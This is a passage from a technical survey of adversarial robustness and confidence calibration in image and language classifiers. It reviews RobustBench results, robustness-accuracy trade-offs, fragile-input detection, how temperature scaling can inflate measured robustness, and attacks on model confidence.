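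They then produced the same effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the training data of a frozen network. The share of test-set birds and cats it recognised fell from 77% to 9%, but the stability of its labels for those pictures fell only from 87% to 82%. The gap between consistency and accuracy grew from 0.060 to 0.175. Correcting for the class proportions reduced it to 0.083, removing about 80% of the increase, so changed proportions can account for most of the increase in this artificial case. They explain less of the gap on the retinal scans, and Kalita and Singh did not find the cause of the rest.

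## Experiments on whether correct or confident predictions withstand perturbation

Most of the retinal networks' wrong predictions did not change under mild perturbations. In a more familiar failure, a network classifies an image correctly but misclassifies it after a change too small to see. Even a network that makes few errors on ordinary test images can fail this way on almost all of them.

### Clean accuracy against adversarial accuracy

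RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of attacks that Croce and colleagues recommend because it lowered almost all the robustness figures that earlier papers had reported. The table shows some of the rankings from April 2026.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
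|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Network with regularised gradients (2020) | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Network trained by controlling its decision boundary (2023) | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| Leader of the ranking (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS, a mixture of an ordinary and a robust network (2024) | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Small network built for provable robustness (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |

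The ordinarily trained network misclassifies fewer of the 10,000 clean test images than the leader does, 522 compared with 632. Under attack, it misclassifies essentially every image, while the leader misclassifies 2,629. Among networks with clean accuracy between 93.6% and 93.8%, adversarial accuracy ranges from 0.26% to 73.71%.

Even these figures are upper bounds. One network's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but an additional attack reduced it to 64.20%. Another network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

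Adversarial accuracy is lower on CIFAR-100, where the top-ranked network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and an adversarial accuracy of 42.66%. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a clean accuracy of 78.80% and an adversarial accuracy of 62.12% for the top network, but the attacker in that test may change each colour value by only 4 steps.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

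The usual way to raise adversarial accuracy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images chosen to fool it. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones to measure how much accuracy they lose on clean images. Where published figures existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 14.0 points less on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet. Only two robust networks were more accurate than the ordinary network with the same or the most similar architecture, and by no more than 0.4 points. The figures for ordinary networks come from papers and model collections with their own training recipes, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

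Among robust networks, however, clean and adversarial accuracy tend to rise together. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison had an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Larger networks and more training images probably improve both accuracies, and the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. Clean errors are therefore some guide to which robust network is better, but ranking by them would also put the ordinarily trained network, whose adversarial accuracy was zero, ahead of all but two of the other CIFAR-10 networks.

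Researchers disagree about whether increasing robustness must reduce accuracy. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2019 that robustness and accuracy can conflict under certain data distributions. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that help predict the class but are sensitive to small perturbations.

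A small example shows how such features create a conflict. Suppose the two classes are +1 and −1, and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the class 90% of the time. There are also 400 weak features, each equal to 0.1 times the class plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has the right sign 97.7% of the time, so a classifier that uses it is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can change the signal in each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1 times the class, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. The strong feature keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it stays at 90%.

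No classifier, however complex, can avoid this conflict, because the attacker can remove all the class information in the weak features by changing each one by only 0.1. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model. When the signal in hard examples is smaller than the allowed perturbation, training on more of them raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers adversarial accuracy on them.

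In other cases the classifier may be at fault. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes an artificial problem in which every linear classifier satisfies

error rate under attack + (clean error rate)^γ ≥ 1

for some exponent γ. As the clean error rate approaches zero, the error rate under attack must approach 1. Nakkiran's reply was that accuracy suffers because the classifiers are too simple, so a richer family of models might do well on both measures. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that both outcomes are possible for one simple type of model. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training costs that model some clean accuracy in some settings and none in others.

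These results are compatible because they concern different data. We don't yet know how closely photographs resemble the example with 400 weak features. In practice, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy varies a lot. *Sparse Fine-Tuning* credits additional unlabelled data with improving it. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network faced a stronger attacker for part of its training. Its clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 77.57%, which is a quarter more errors, while its accuracy against AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

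### Predicting adversarial accuracy from benchmark scores

Other test scores might predict adversarial accuracy better than clean errors do. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared the adversarial accuracy of 118 ImageNet models with their scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library for measuring how closely models resemble biological vision. Some benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from primate brains, others compare its behaviour with people's, and the engineering benchmarks measure performance on tasks such as classifying low-contrast or unfamiliar images.

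The attacker could change each colour value by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 step out of 255. Most of the models had no special protection, so larger changes would have pushed the measured robustness of many towards zero, leaving little difference between models to explain.

The average engineering score explained at most 27% of the variance in adversarial accuracy (a correlation of about 0.52). With changes of a full step, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The average brain score explained at most 13% and the average behavioural score about 7%.

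Some individual benchmarks did much better. The best included tests that combine one object's shape with another's texture and count how often the model goes by the shape. Relying on shape may make a model more robust, but the sample included models trained on adversarial images, and that training may have affected both their reliance on shape and their robustness. With 106 benchmarks and three attack sizes, a few strong correlations could also arise by chance.

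### Correct predictions that a rotation can break

Adversarial accuracy is an average, so users can't use it to identify which predictions to distrust. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray tested individual images by making 50 copies of each, randomly rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 3 pixels. An image's neighbour accuracy is the share of these copies and the original that the network classifies correctly. They called an image a weak point if its neighbour accuracy was below 0.75.

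Their three CIFAR-10 networks classified between 89.0% and 90.6% of the test images correctly, but 42% of the test images were weak points. Each network misclassified at most 11% of the images, so at least 31% were weak points that it classified correctly. Much of the weakness seems to come from the image and not the network, since neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of the networks for 60% of CIFAR-10 images.

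Zhong and colleagues compared three ways of finding weak points. The simplest method flags images whose confidence is below a cutoff. Their white-box method trains a small network to recognise weak points from the classifier's internal features. Their black-box method makes 15 altered copies of the image, calculates the share of copies that the classifier puts in each class, and adds up the squares of these shares. The sum is 1 if all the copies get the same class and falls as the predictions spread out, so a low sum marks a weak point.

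The table gives results for one type of network, a ResNet. The totals in the second column are approximate because they come from the published detection scores. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, has about 26,000 test images, and the other two datasets have 10,000 each.

| Dataset | Weak points | Low confidence: found (false alarms) | White-box: found (false alarms) | Black-box: found (false alarms) |
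|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,100 | 1,218 (206) | 3,844 (764) | 4,714 (257) |
| SVHN | 8,800 | 1,665 (142) | 6,814 (2,530) | 8,371 (365) |
| FashionMNIST | 6,500 | 428 (11) | 6,034 (873) | 6,422 (81) |

Low confidence was a reliable sign of weakness, since 86% to 97% of the flagged images were weak points. But it missed 76% to 93% of the weak points, many of which the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. The comparison somewhat understates how many weak points confidence can detect, because a higher cutoff would have found more of them, though with more false alarms. The cutoff produced only 11 false alarms on FashionMNIST, so it could easily have been higher there.

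Across all nine combinations of network and dataset, the white-box method had an average F1 score of 76.9% and a best of 91.4%. The F1 score is high only if a method finds most weak points and raises few false alarms. The black-box method averaged 96.5% and reached 99.1%. Its higher scores are less surprising given that it applies the same rotations and shifts that define a weak point, in effect measuring stability again with fewer copies.

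Weak points also lay closer to other classes in the networks' internal features. Zhong and colleagues divided each image's distance from the centre of its own class by its distance from the nearest other centre. For one CIFAR-10 network, this ratio averaged 0.80 for weak points and 0.56 for the rest. The network's output might therefore be enough to identify fragile images without altering them.

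### When the logit margin finds fragile inputs

That depends on margin consistency, the property that the logit margin and the input margin rank all inputs in the same order. An input is fragile at size ε if its input margin is at most ε. Ngnawé and colleagues prove in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some threshold on the logit margin separates the fragile inputs from the robust ones without error.

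If input margin and logit margin rank the images in the same order, the fragile inputs come first in both rankings, so a logit threshold can separate them from the robust ones. If the rankings differ, the logit ranking puts at least one pair of images in the wrong order. Suppose image P has an input margin of 4 colour steps and a logit margin of 5, while image Q has an input margin of 10 steps and a logit margin of 3. At ε = 8 steps, P is fragile and Q is robust, but any logit threshold high enough to flag P also flags Q.

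Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the input margins of all 10,000 test images for 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They used the FAB attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips a prediction. The attack can miss a closer point on the boundary, so its estimates may be too large. As a check, they counted the correctly classified images with an estimated margin above 8 steps and compared the result with adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack. On average, the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

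For 30 of the 32 networks, the Kendall correlation between the two margins was between 0.68 and 0.86. A correlation of 0.75 means that both margins put about seven in eight pairs of images in the same order. For the same 30 networks, the logit margin predicted which images were fragile at 8 steps with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98.

The two exceptions were CIFAR-10 networks with correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. Their AUROCs were 0.67 and 0.83, but for both networks, a threshold high enough to catch 95% of the fragile images would also flag about 83% of the robust ones, compared with 12% to 33% for the other networks.

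Both exceptions came from training methods that enlarge the input margin directly. This may have weakened the input margin's link with the logit margin, although the experiments did not test that explanation. Margin consistency is a separate property from robustness. One of the exceptions, the 2023 network in the RobustBench table above, had an adversarial accuracy of 63.89%, among the highest in the study. A CIFAR-100 network with an adversarial accuracy of only 18.95% had a correlation of 0.83 between the two margins.

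Ngnawé and colleagues partly improved the correlations in the exceptions by training a small additional network to estimate the input margin from the internal features, using 5,000 training images. The correlations rose from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62.

They suspect that margin consistency arises when the internal features preserve distances near the boundary, up to a constant factor. Limiting how fast the logits can change is not enough to produce it.

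These results support using small logit margins to find fragile predictions, but only in networks trained for robustness. An attacker can flip every prediction of the ordinarily trained network in the RobustBench table at size ε, so the margin cannot separate fragile inputs from robust ones at that size. The correlations were also measured on unmodified test images. Kalita and Singh's attacks showed that an attacker can push an image well past the boundary and give the wrong class a large lead, which would make the image look robust.

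### Wrong predictions lie closer to the boundary

Wrong predictions tend to be more fragile than correct ones, though correct ones can be fragile too. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng measured this for a ResNet-18 trained in three ways. One of these, "reversed" training, perturbs each image to make it easier to classify, which is the opposite of adversarial training.

| Training | Median input margin, correct (× 10⁻⁴) | Median input margin, wrong (× 10⁻⁴) | AUROC for finding errors |
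|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

With ordinary training, the median margin was about five times as large for correct predictions as for wrong ones, but both were tiny. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 8 steps is 35 times the median margin for correct predictions.

Making a network more robust may or may not make its errors easier to detect. In one network, adversarial training made correct predictions almost four times as hard to flip, but it also made wrong ones three times as hard to flip, so the input margin was no better at distinguishing them. In another network, adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955.

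Yan and Weng's own method pushes the boundary away from training images that the network classifies correctly and pulls it towards those it gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had an AUROC of 0.959 when they ranked predictions by input margin and 0.937 when they ranked them by confidence. On ImageNet, confidence scored higher, at 0.868 compared with 0.847 for input margin.

The fastest input-margin estimate tested divides the gap between two logits by the rate at which that gap shrinks as the input changes in one direction. The logit margin does not account for this rate. The estimate processed 825 images a second, compared with 952 for plain confidence, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.957.

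Even confident errors can be fragile. In *MiniFool*, Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) attacked about 200 correctly classified and 200 misclassified images of handwritten digits. Their attack balances the size of the changes to the image against the network's remaining confidence in its original answer. As they allowed larger changes, this confidence fell much faster for the misclassified images than for the correctly classified ones. The network had called one "9" an "8" with almost 99% confidence, but after the attack it called the image a "9" with 83% confidence. It classified about 80% of the misclassified images correctly after the attack, although the attack was designed only to move it away from its first answer.

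This seems to conflict with Kalita and Singh's finding that label stability barely helped find confident errors. But they used a few fixed, mild perturbations, while an attack searches for the direction in which the prediction is easiest to change. An input can keep its predicted label under a slight blur and still be close to the decision boundary in another direction.

### Counting only confident failures

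A measure called RoMA takes both the predicted class and the confidence into account. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, count a perturbed input as a failure only if the network changes its answer and gives the new answer a confidence of at least δ. Their reason is that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. The score for an input x is

score(x) = Pr(the prediction for x′ is the same as for x, or its confidence is below δ)

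where x′ is a random perturbation of x in which no colour value changes by more than ε.

Failures may be too rare to count directly, so Levy and Katz extrapolate. For each perturbed copy, they record the highest confidence the network gives to any class other than its original answer. They fit a normal distribution to these values and calculate how much of it lies above the threshold δ. In their worked example, the values for 10,000 copies of one image had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A δ of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of about 96%.

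The same figures show how lenient the measure can be. A new class had a mean probability of 0.499, so its probability exceeded 0.5 on almost half the copies. A class with a probability above 0.5 is always the predicted class, so the network changed its answer on at least that many copies. Only about 4% of copies counted as failures, because the other changed answers had a confidence below 0.6. A high enough temperature would raise the score to 100% without changing any answers.

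The extrapolation is also fragile. Only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had values that passed a normality test. For the others, Levy and Katz first apply a Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value c with (c^λ − 1)/λ, where λ is the value that brings the distribution closest to normal. In their main experiment, about 9.5% of the images still failed the test and got no score. They cite an aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours, but a sample of 1,000 copies can't confirm that the normal curve is accurate for events that rare.

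With δ = 0.6 and ε = 0.04, the average failure rate of the CIFAR-10 network ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. An overall average would not show this difference, which matters if some classes are more critical than others.

The average RoMA score across the ten classes was about 98%, but the perturbations were random. An ε of 0.04 is about 10 colour steps, more than the 8 steps that reduced the adversarial accuracy of RobustBench's ordinarily trained network to zero. The two networks are different, but a high RoMA score is not evidence that predictions would withstand an adversarial attack. It also doesn't show that they are correct, because RoMA compares each new prediction with the network's original prediction, not with the label.

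## Experiments that change a model's confidence

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that changing the temperature can triple a model's measured adversarial accuracy, although it should have no effect because it leaves every predicted class unchanged.

### A threefold gain from temperature alone

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. It classified 88.96% of the unaltered test reviews correctly, with an average confidence of 97.08%. They then ran four attack programs, which search for small changes in wording or spelling that produce a wrong answer. TextFooler, which replaces words, reduced accuracy to 17.82%.

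Next, they divided the logits by a temperature far below 1, which raised the average confidence to 99.98%. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but measured accuracy under TextFooler rose to 54.35%. Under DeepWordBug, which changes individual characters, it rose from 20.11% to 65.60%.

The model was no more robust than before, because both versions give the same answer to every possible text, so any altered review that fools the original also fools the more confident version. The more confident version's true accuracy under TextFooler's permitted changes is therefore at most 17.82%. TextFooler had failed to find altered reviews that it found before. The low-confidence count would also have been misleading, since with an average confidence of 99.98%, at most 0.2% of the predictions on clean reviews could have had a confidence below 0.9.

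### How extreme confidence hides the search signal

These attacks try changes to a text and keep those that most reduce the probability of the model's current answer. Suppose a review has a logit margin of 4, which gives a confidence of 0.982. Replacing one word lowers the margin to 3 and the confidence to 0.953, while replacing another word changes neither. The attack keeps the first replacement and tries further changes to the modified review.

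At a temperature of 0.05, the margins of 4 and 3 become 80 and 60, and a computer rounds both confidences to 1. The two replacements then look equally useless, although the first still brings the review closer to the decision boundary. Gradient-based attacks have the same difficulty, because the slope of a probability this close to 1 is practically zero. An attack that compared logits would avoid most of this problem, since dividing all logits by the same number preserves their relative changes.

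Very low confidence had a similar but weaker effect. Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until the average confidence was 50.00007%, barely above the minimum for two classes. Measured accuracy rose from 17.82% to 20.98% under TextFooler and from 20.11% to 32.18% under DeepWordBug. The model therefore seemed more robust both when almost none of its predictions counted as low-confidence and when almost all of them did.

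Some classifiers have near-maximal confidence without any change of temperature. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network with a median confidence above 0.99999. Its logit margins varied widely, from 3.9 at the tenth percentile to 21.0 at the ninetieth, but margins of 15 and 20 give almost the same confidence.

### Recalibrating before the attack

An attacker can get the signal back by changing the temperature again. Raina and colleagues searched for misleading reviews on a copy of the model with rescaled logits, then tested those reviews on the unaltered model. They chose the new temperature with a simple method, which fits the probabilities to a set of labelled reviews, and a slower one, which runs an attack at several temperatures and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy.

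The table gives results for TextFooler. "Normalised gradients" means that training rescales every update to a standard length.

| Model | Average confidence on clean reviews | Measured accuracy under attack | After simple recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 17.82% | – |
| Original at a very low temperature | 99.98% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| Original at a very high temperature | 50.00% | 20.98% | 21.89% |
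| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| DDi-AT, an adversarial training method | 99.97% | 56.54% | 18.36% |
| PGD-K, another such method, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 58.02% | 17.73% |

Simple recalibration removed the whole apparent gain at the very low temperature. It did not work at the very high temperature, but the slower method brought the figure there down to 17.82% as well.

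The last three rows show that the same illusion can arise by accident. DDi-AT had given promising results on images, and here it seemed to make the model three times as robust. Raina and colleagues traced the model's overconfidence to DDi-AT's normalised gradients. Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary training produced most of the same apparent gain. After recalibration, the DDi-AT model was barely more robust than the original.

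A count of errors under attack includes only the errors that one search found, so the count can fall because the search got worse. Fuzzing has the same weakness, but here the model itself made the search worse. Comparing two models with the same attack and the same budget is still unfair if one of them gives the attack less information to guide its search. Raina and colleagues recommend rescaling the temperature in every robustness evaluation.

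### Raising the temperature during training

Changing the temperature during training, by contrast, affects the weights the model learns, so it can move the decision boundaries. Raina and colleagues trained models at a temperature of 200 and recalibrated them before each attack to rule out the illusion of robustness. The table compares these models with ones trained at the usual temperature of 1. Both sets of models used normalised gradients.

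| Test on film reviews | Training temperature 1 | Training temperature 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.56% | 87.55% |
| BAE, a word-level attack | 32.40% | 35.83% |
| TextFooler | 18.79% | 26.83% |
| PWWS, a word-level attack | 21.36% | 31.49% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11% | 35.18% |

The model lost one percentage point of clean accuracy and gained between 3 and 14 points under attack. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the standard deviation between runs was over 4 points for TextFooler and DeepWordBug. The higher temperature also helped when combined with four adversarial training methods, provided the model had not trained on the attack. When a model had already trained on DeepWordBug's altered reviews, the higher temperature slightly reduced its accuracy against DeepWordBug, from 37.43% to 36.40%.

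Raina and colleagues suggest that training at a high temperature makes predictions harder to flip because the model must push its logits further apart to fit the labels. But a wider logit margin does not necessarily mean a wider input margin, so accuracy after recalibration is better evidence of a real gain in robustness.

### What adversarial training does to confidence

Adversarial training usually lowers confidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ordinary networks were highly confident in both correct and wrong predictions, while the robust ones were generally less confident in both.

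A robust network can therefore make more low-confidence predictions than a fragile one. Bunzel found that it usually makes more errors on clean images too, so someone who compared the networks by these counts alone could easily choose the fragile one.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give a mathematical reason for the lower confidence. Consider a task with two classes, A and B, and an input whose true label is A with probability z. Ordinary training on unlimited data leads the network to give A the probability z. Now suppose that an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct class by β. If the network gives A the probability α on the clean input, its average loss under attack is

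−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

and this is smallest when

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best α is 0.74. The network becomes less confident on the clean input because a confident answer incurs a larger loss when the label is B.

The same formula shows why low confidence is a poor measure of such a network's robustness. β is how much an attack can still move the network's probabilities, so a more robust network has a smaller β. If β falls from 0.2 to 0.05, α rises to 0.86. Among networks that fit this description, the more robust ones would be more confident. The argument assumes two classes and an attacker equally strong against both, so it can't predict the confidence of a real network with ten classes.

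Architecture also affects confidence, and comparisons across designs show that low confidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. Grabinski and colleagues found two unusual designs that had very low confidence with or without adversarial training. One rescales the network's internal features, and the other combines three networks. A robust network with a different activation function (the function applied to each neuron's output) stayed confident in its correct predictions.

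### Lower confidence and calibration

Grabinski and colleagues measure overconfidence as the average confidence of wrong predictions. Raising the temperature of any network lowers this figure, so a lower figure does not show that the network's confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones any better. On clean CIFAR images, confidence separated them about equally well in the robust and ordinary networks.

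The difference appeared under projected gradient descent, the attack that Kalita and Singh also used. The ordinary networks became more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones, while confidence still helped to identify the robust networks' errors. But many of the robust networks had been trained on attacks of this type. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that under a different attack, Squares, confidence was equally good at detecting errors in both groups.

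It is less clear whether robust networks are better calibrated. Grabinski and colleagues report an average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for robust networks and 0.67 for ordinary ones. The 0.67 figure is hard to accept under the usual definition. A network that is right 95% of the time and overconfident at every level has a calibration error of at most 0.05, because its average confidence can't exceed 1. The figure may come from a version of the measure that gives more weight to the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues also write that robust networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

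A larger comparison found no general improvement. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 ImageNet models and found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration. They also compared 11 adversarially trained models with ordinary versions of the same models:

| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82% | 74% |
| Share of clean accuracy kept under attack | 12% | 52% |
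| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

Calibration was slightly worse after adversarial training, but with only 11 pairs the difference could easily be due to chance. The calibration errors are much smaller than those above because Hesse and colleagues combine the usual measure with a second one, so the two scales are not comparable. They suggest that the improvement Grabinski and colleagues saw may not extend beyond ResNets.

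Robustness and calibration can improve together without adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 models with versions trained with a modern recipe for 600 passes through the data. The share of accuracy kept under attack rose from 12% to 47%, and the calibration error fell from 0.0044 to 0.0030. The adversarially trained models became more robust by a similar amount, but their calibration did not improve.

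*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) offers one reason why adversarial training does not necessarily improve calibration. Networks often misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence, so training on these examples mainly corrects overconfidence and does little to correct underconfidence in correct predictions. In one example, a tiny perturbation left a well-trained network's prediction correct but reduced its confidence to 2.3%. This fits the finding by Croce and colleagues that robust networks are often underconfident.

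### Changing confidence while every prediction stays fixed

Changing the temperature rescales the confidence of every prediction but mostly preserves their ranking from most to least confident. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that small changes to the images can reverse this ranking without changing any predicted class. They used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and changed each colour value by at most 1.3 steps out of 255.

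To measure the damage, the researchers ranked the predictions by confidence and averaged the error rates among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. This average is low if the wrong predictions are the least confident ones.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Average error rate before | Average error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.01% | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| Ten ResNet-50 networks combined | 77.82% | 0.063 | 0.511 |
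| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.67% | 0.069 | 0.553 |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 76.56% | 0.073 | 0.570 |

For a network with ResNet-50's accuracy, a random ranking would score 0.24, and the worst possible ranking, which puts every error ahead of every correct prediction, would score 0.58. The altered images therefore made the ranking almost as bad as it could be. Nearly all of EfficientNet-B0's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

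SelectiveNet, a network built to reject doubtful inputs, did no better. It has a separate output that decides whether to accept each prediction. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 77.8% of the images and got 0.67% of those wrong. On altered images, with the same share accepted, it got 8.29% of the accepted images wrong. Its error rate on all the images, accepted and rejected, was 6.46%, so nearly every error was among the accepted predictions, and the error rate was higher than if it had rejected nothing.

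These experiments do not undermine the evidence that low confidence indicates errors on ordinary images. Galil and El-Yaniv chose the changes knowing which predictions were correct, and accidental noise would be very unlikely to have the same effect. But the experiments show that a model can fail seriously without its error count changing, so monitoring accuracy alone would not detect the failure.

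Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training protects confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv found no significant benefit, although their adversarially trained network resisted the smallest changes better. At a tenth of the limit in the table, its average error rate rose to 0.145, while the ordinary version's rose to 0.292. They tested only one adversarially trained network, and its training method was designed mainly to improve accuracy on clean images.

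Ledda and colleagues tested 23 RobustBench networks and concluded that networks robust to ordinary attacks are also more robust to attacks on their confidence. Their argument is more convincing for attacks that make a network unsure than for those that make it overconfident. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so a network whose predictions are hard to flip is also hard to push to maximum uncertainty. An attacker can make a network overconfident without crossing a boundary, but Ledda and colleagues argue that a robust network starts with lower confidence, so the attacker must raise it further to reach a given level.

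Other experiments are less encouraging. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an adversarially trained model was less accurate than an undefended one at every strength of an attack aimed at entropy. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) tested a wide range of defences and recalibration methods against attacks that change a model's confidence, and found that they still had significant limitations.

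### Confidence in the answers of vision-language models

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, extended this work to models that answer questions about images. They tested four models on three sets of questions. They changed each image's pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 and required the written answer to stay identical, character for character. Each of the 12 combinations of model and question set had 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly.

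The seven confidence scores included the probability of the answer's words and estimates that small classifiers make from the model's internal activity. On the original images, the median AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83. On the altered images, the median was 0.09 or lower in every combination, and 83 of the 84 individual results were below the chance level of 0.5. The other was 0.52.

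As in Galil and El-Yaniv's experiments, the changes depended on knowing which answers were correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried a version that did not use this knowledge and instead treated confident answers as correct. For the two scores they could test fairly, the median AUROC was between 0.29 and 0.44, which is a much smaller reversal but still below chance.

They then measured the effect on a system that accepts only confident answers, setting its threshold to accept 10% of wrong answers on the original images. In the worst case, changing the images made it accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model and question set, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, although accepting every answer would have given 50%. In all 12 combinations, changes aimed directly at the system made it less accurate than accepting every answer, once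 they adjusted for how often each model is normally wrong.

Using a second, independently trained model to judge the answers helped only when the attacker had no access to it. Its average AUROC was 0.655 on the original images, 0.571 on images altered to mislead the first model, and 0.287 when the attacker had full access to both models. Training the small classifiers to resist the alterations did not solve the problem either. In one case, it raised the AUROC on altered images from 0.061 to 0.385 but lowered it on the original images from 0.865 to 0.629.

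These figures may overstate the threat, because the attacker needs the model's internal weights and control over the image, and must compute a separate change for each image. Some of the changes are visible on close inspection, and strong JPEG compression reduced the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. Results for long answers were mixed. With answers of roughly 80 to 100 words or word fragments, the scores from internal activity kept an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62 in two of the four models, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not explain why those two differed from the other two.

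## Comparisons of many models on corrupted and newly collected data

Most of the experiments so far altered the inputs or the confidence of a few models, but a team may instead have to choose one of a hundred trained models. It knows how many errors each model makes on the ordinary test set and wants to know which will make the fewest on damaged images or on photographs from a new source. The team can count these errors if the new images have labels, but otherwise it can only count each model's low-confidence predictions.

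### Errors on ImageNet-C

A model tested on ImageNet-C gets a separate error rate for each corruption at each level of severity. Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassifies an average of 92.3% of images with specks of coloured noise but only 56.5% of brightened ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's:

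corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over the five levels) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A second score, the relative mCE, counts only the errors that the corruption adds. It subtracts the clean error rate before dividing:

relative corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates minus its clean error rate) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

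The two scores can favour different models. The table compares AlexNet with ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, on pixelated images.

| | Clean error rate | Average error rate when pixelated | Increase | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 71.8% | 28.3 points | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 55.3% | 31.4 points | 77 | 111 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on the pixelated images, but it loses more accuracy relative to clean images. The same is true over all 15 corruptions, where its mCE is 76.7 and its relative mCE is 105.0. On average, it misclassifies about 61% of the corrupted images, compared with 79% for AlexNet.

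ResNet-50 is the better choice for anyone who needs correct answers on damaged images. The relative score is more useful for judging whether newer networks are less sensitive to damage or just more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that higher accuracy explains most of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

The relative score also has weaknesses. The classifier described earlier that always answers "cat" would get a perfect relative mCE of 0. Mild corruptions can also have a large effect on the average, because they make the denominator small. For example, JPEG compression adds only 17.2 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate, and the small network SqueezeNet has a relative corruption error of 229 on it. Without JPEG compression, SqueezeNet's relative mCE would be about 110 instead of 117.9.

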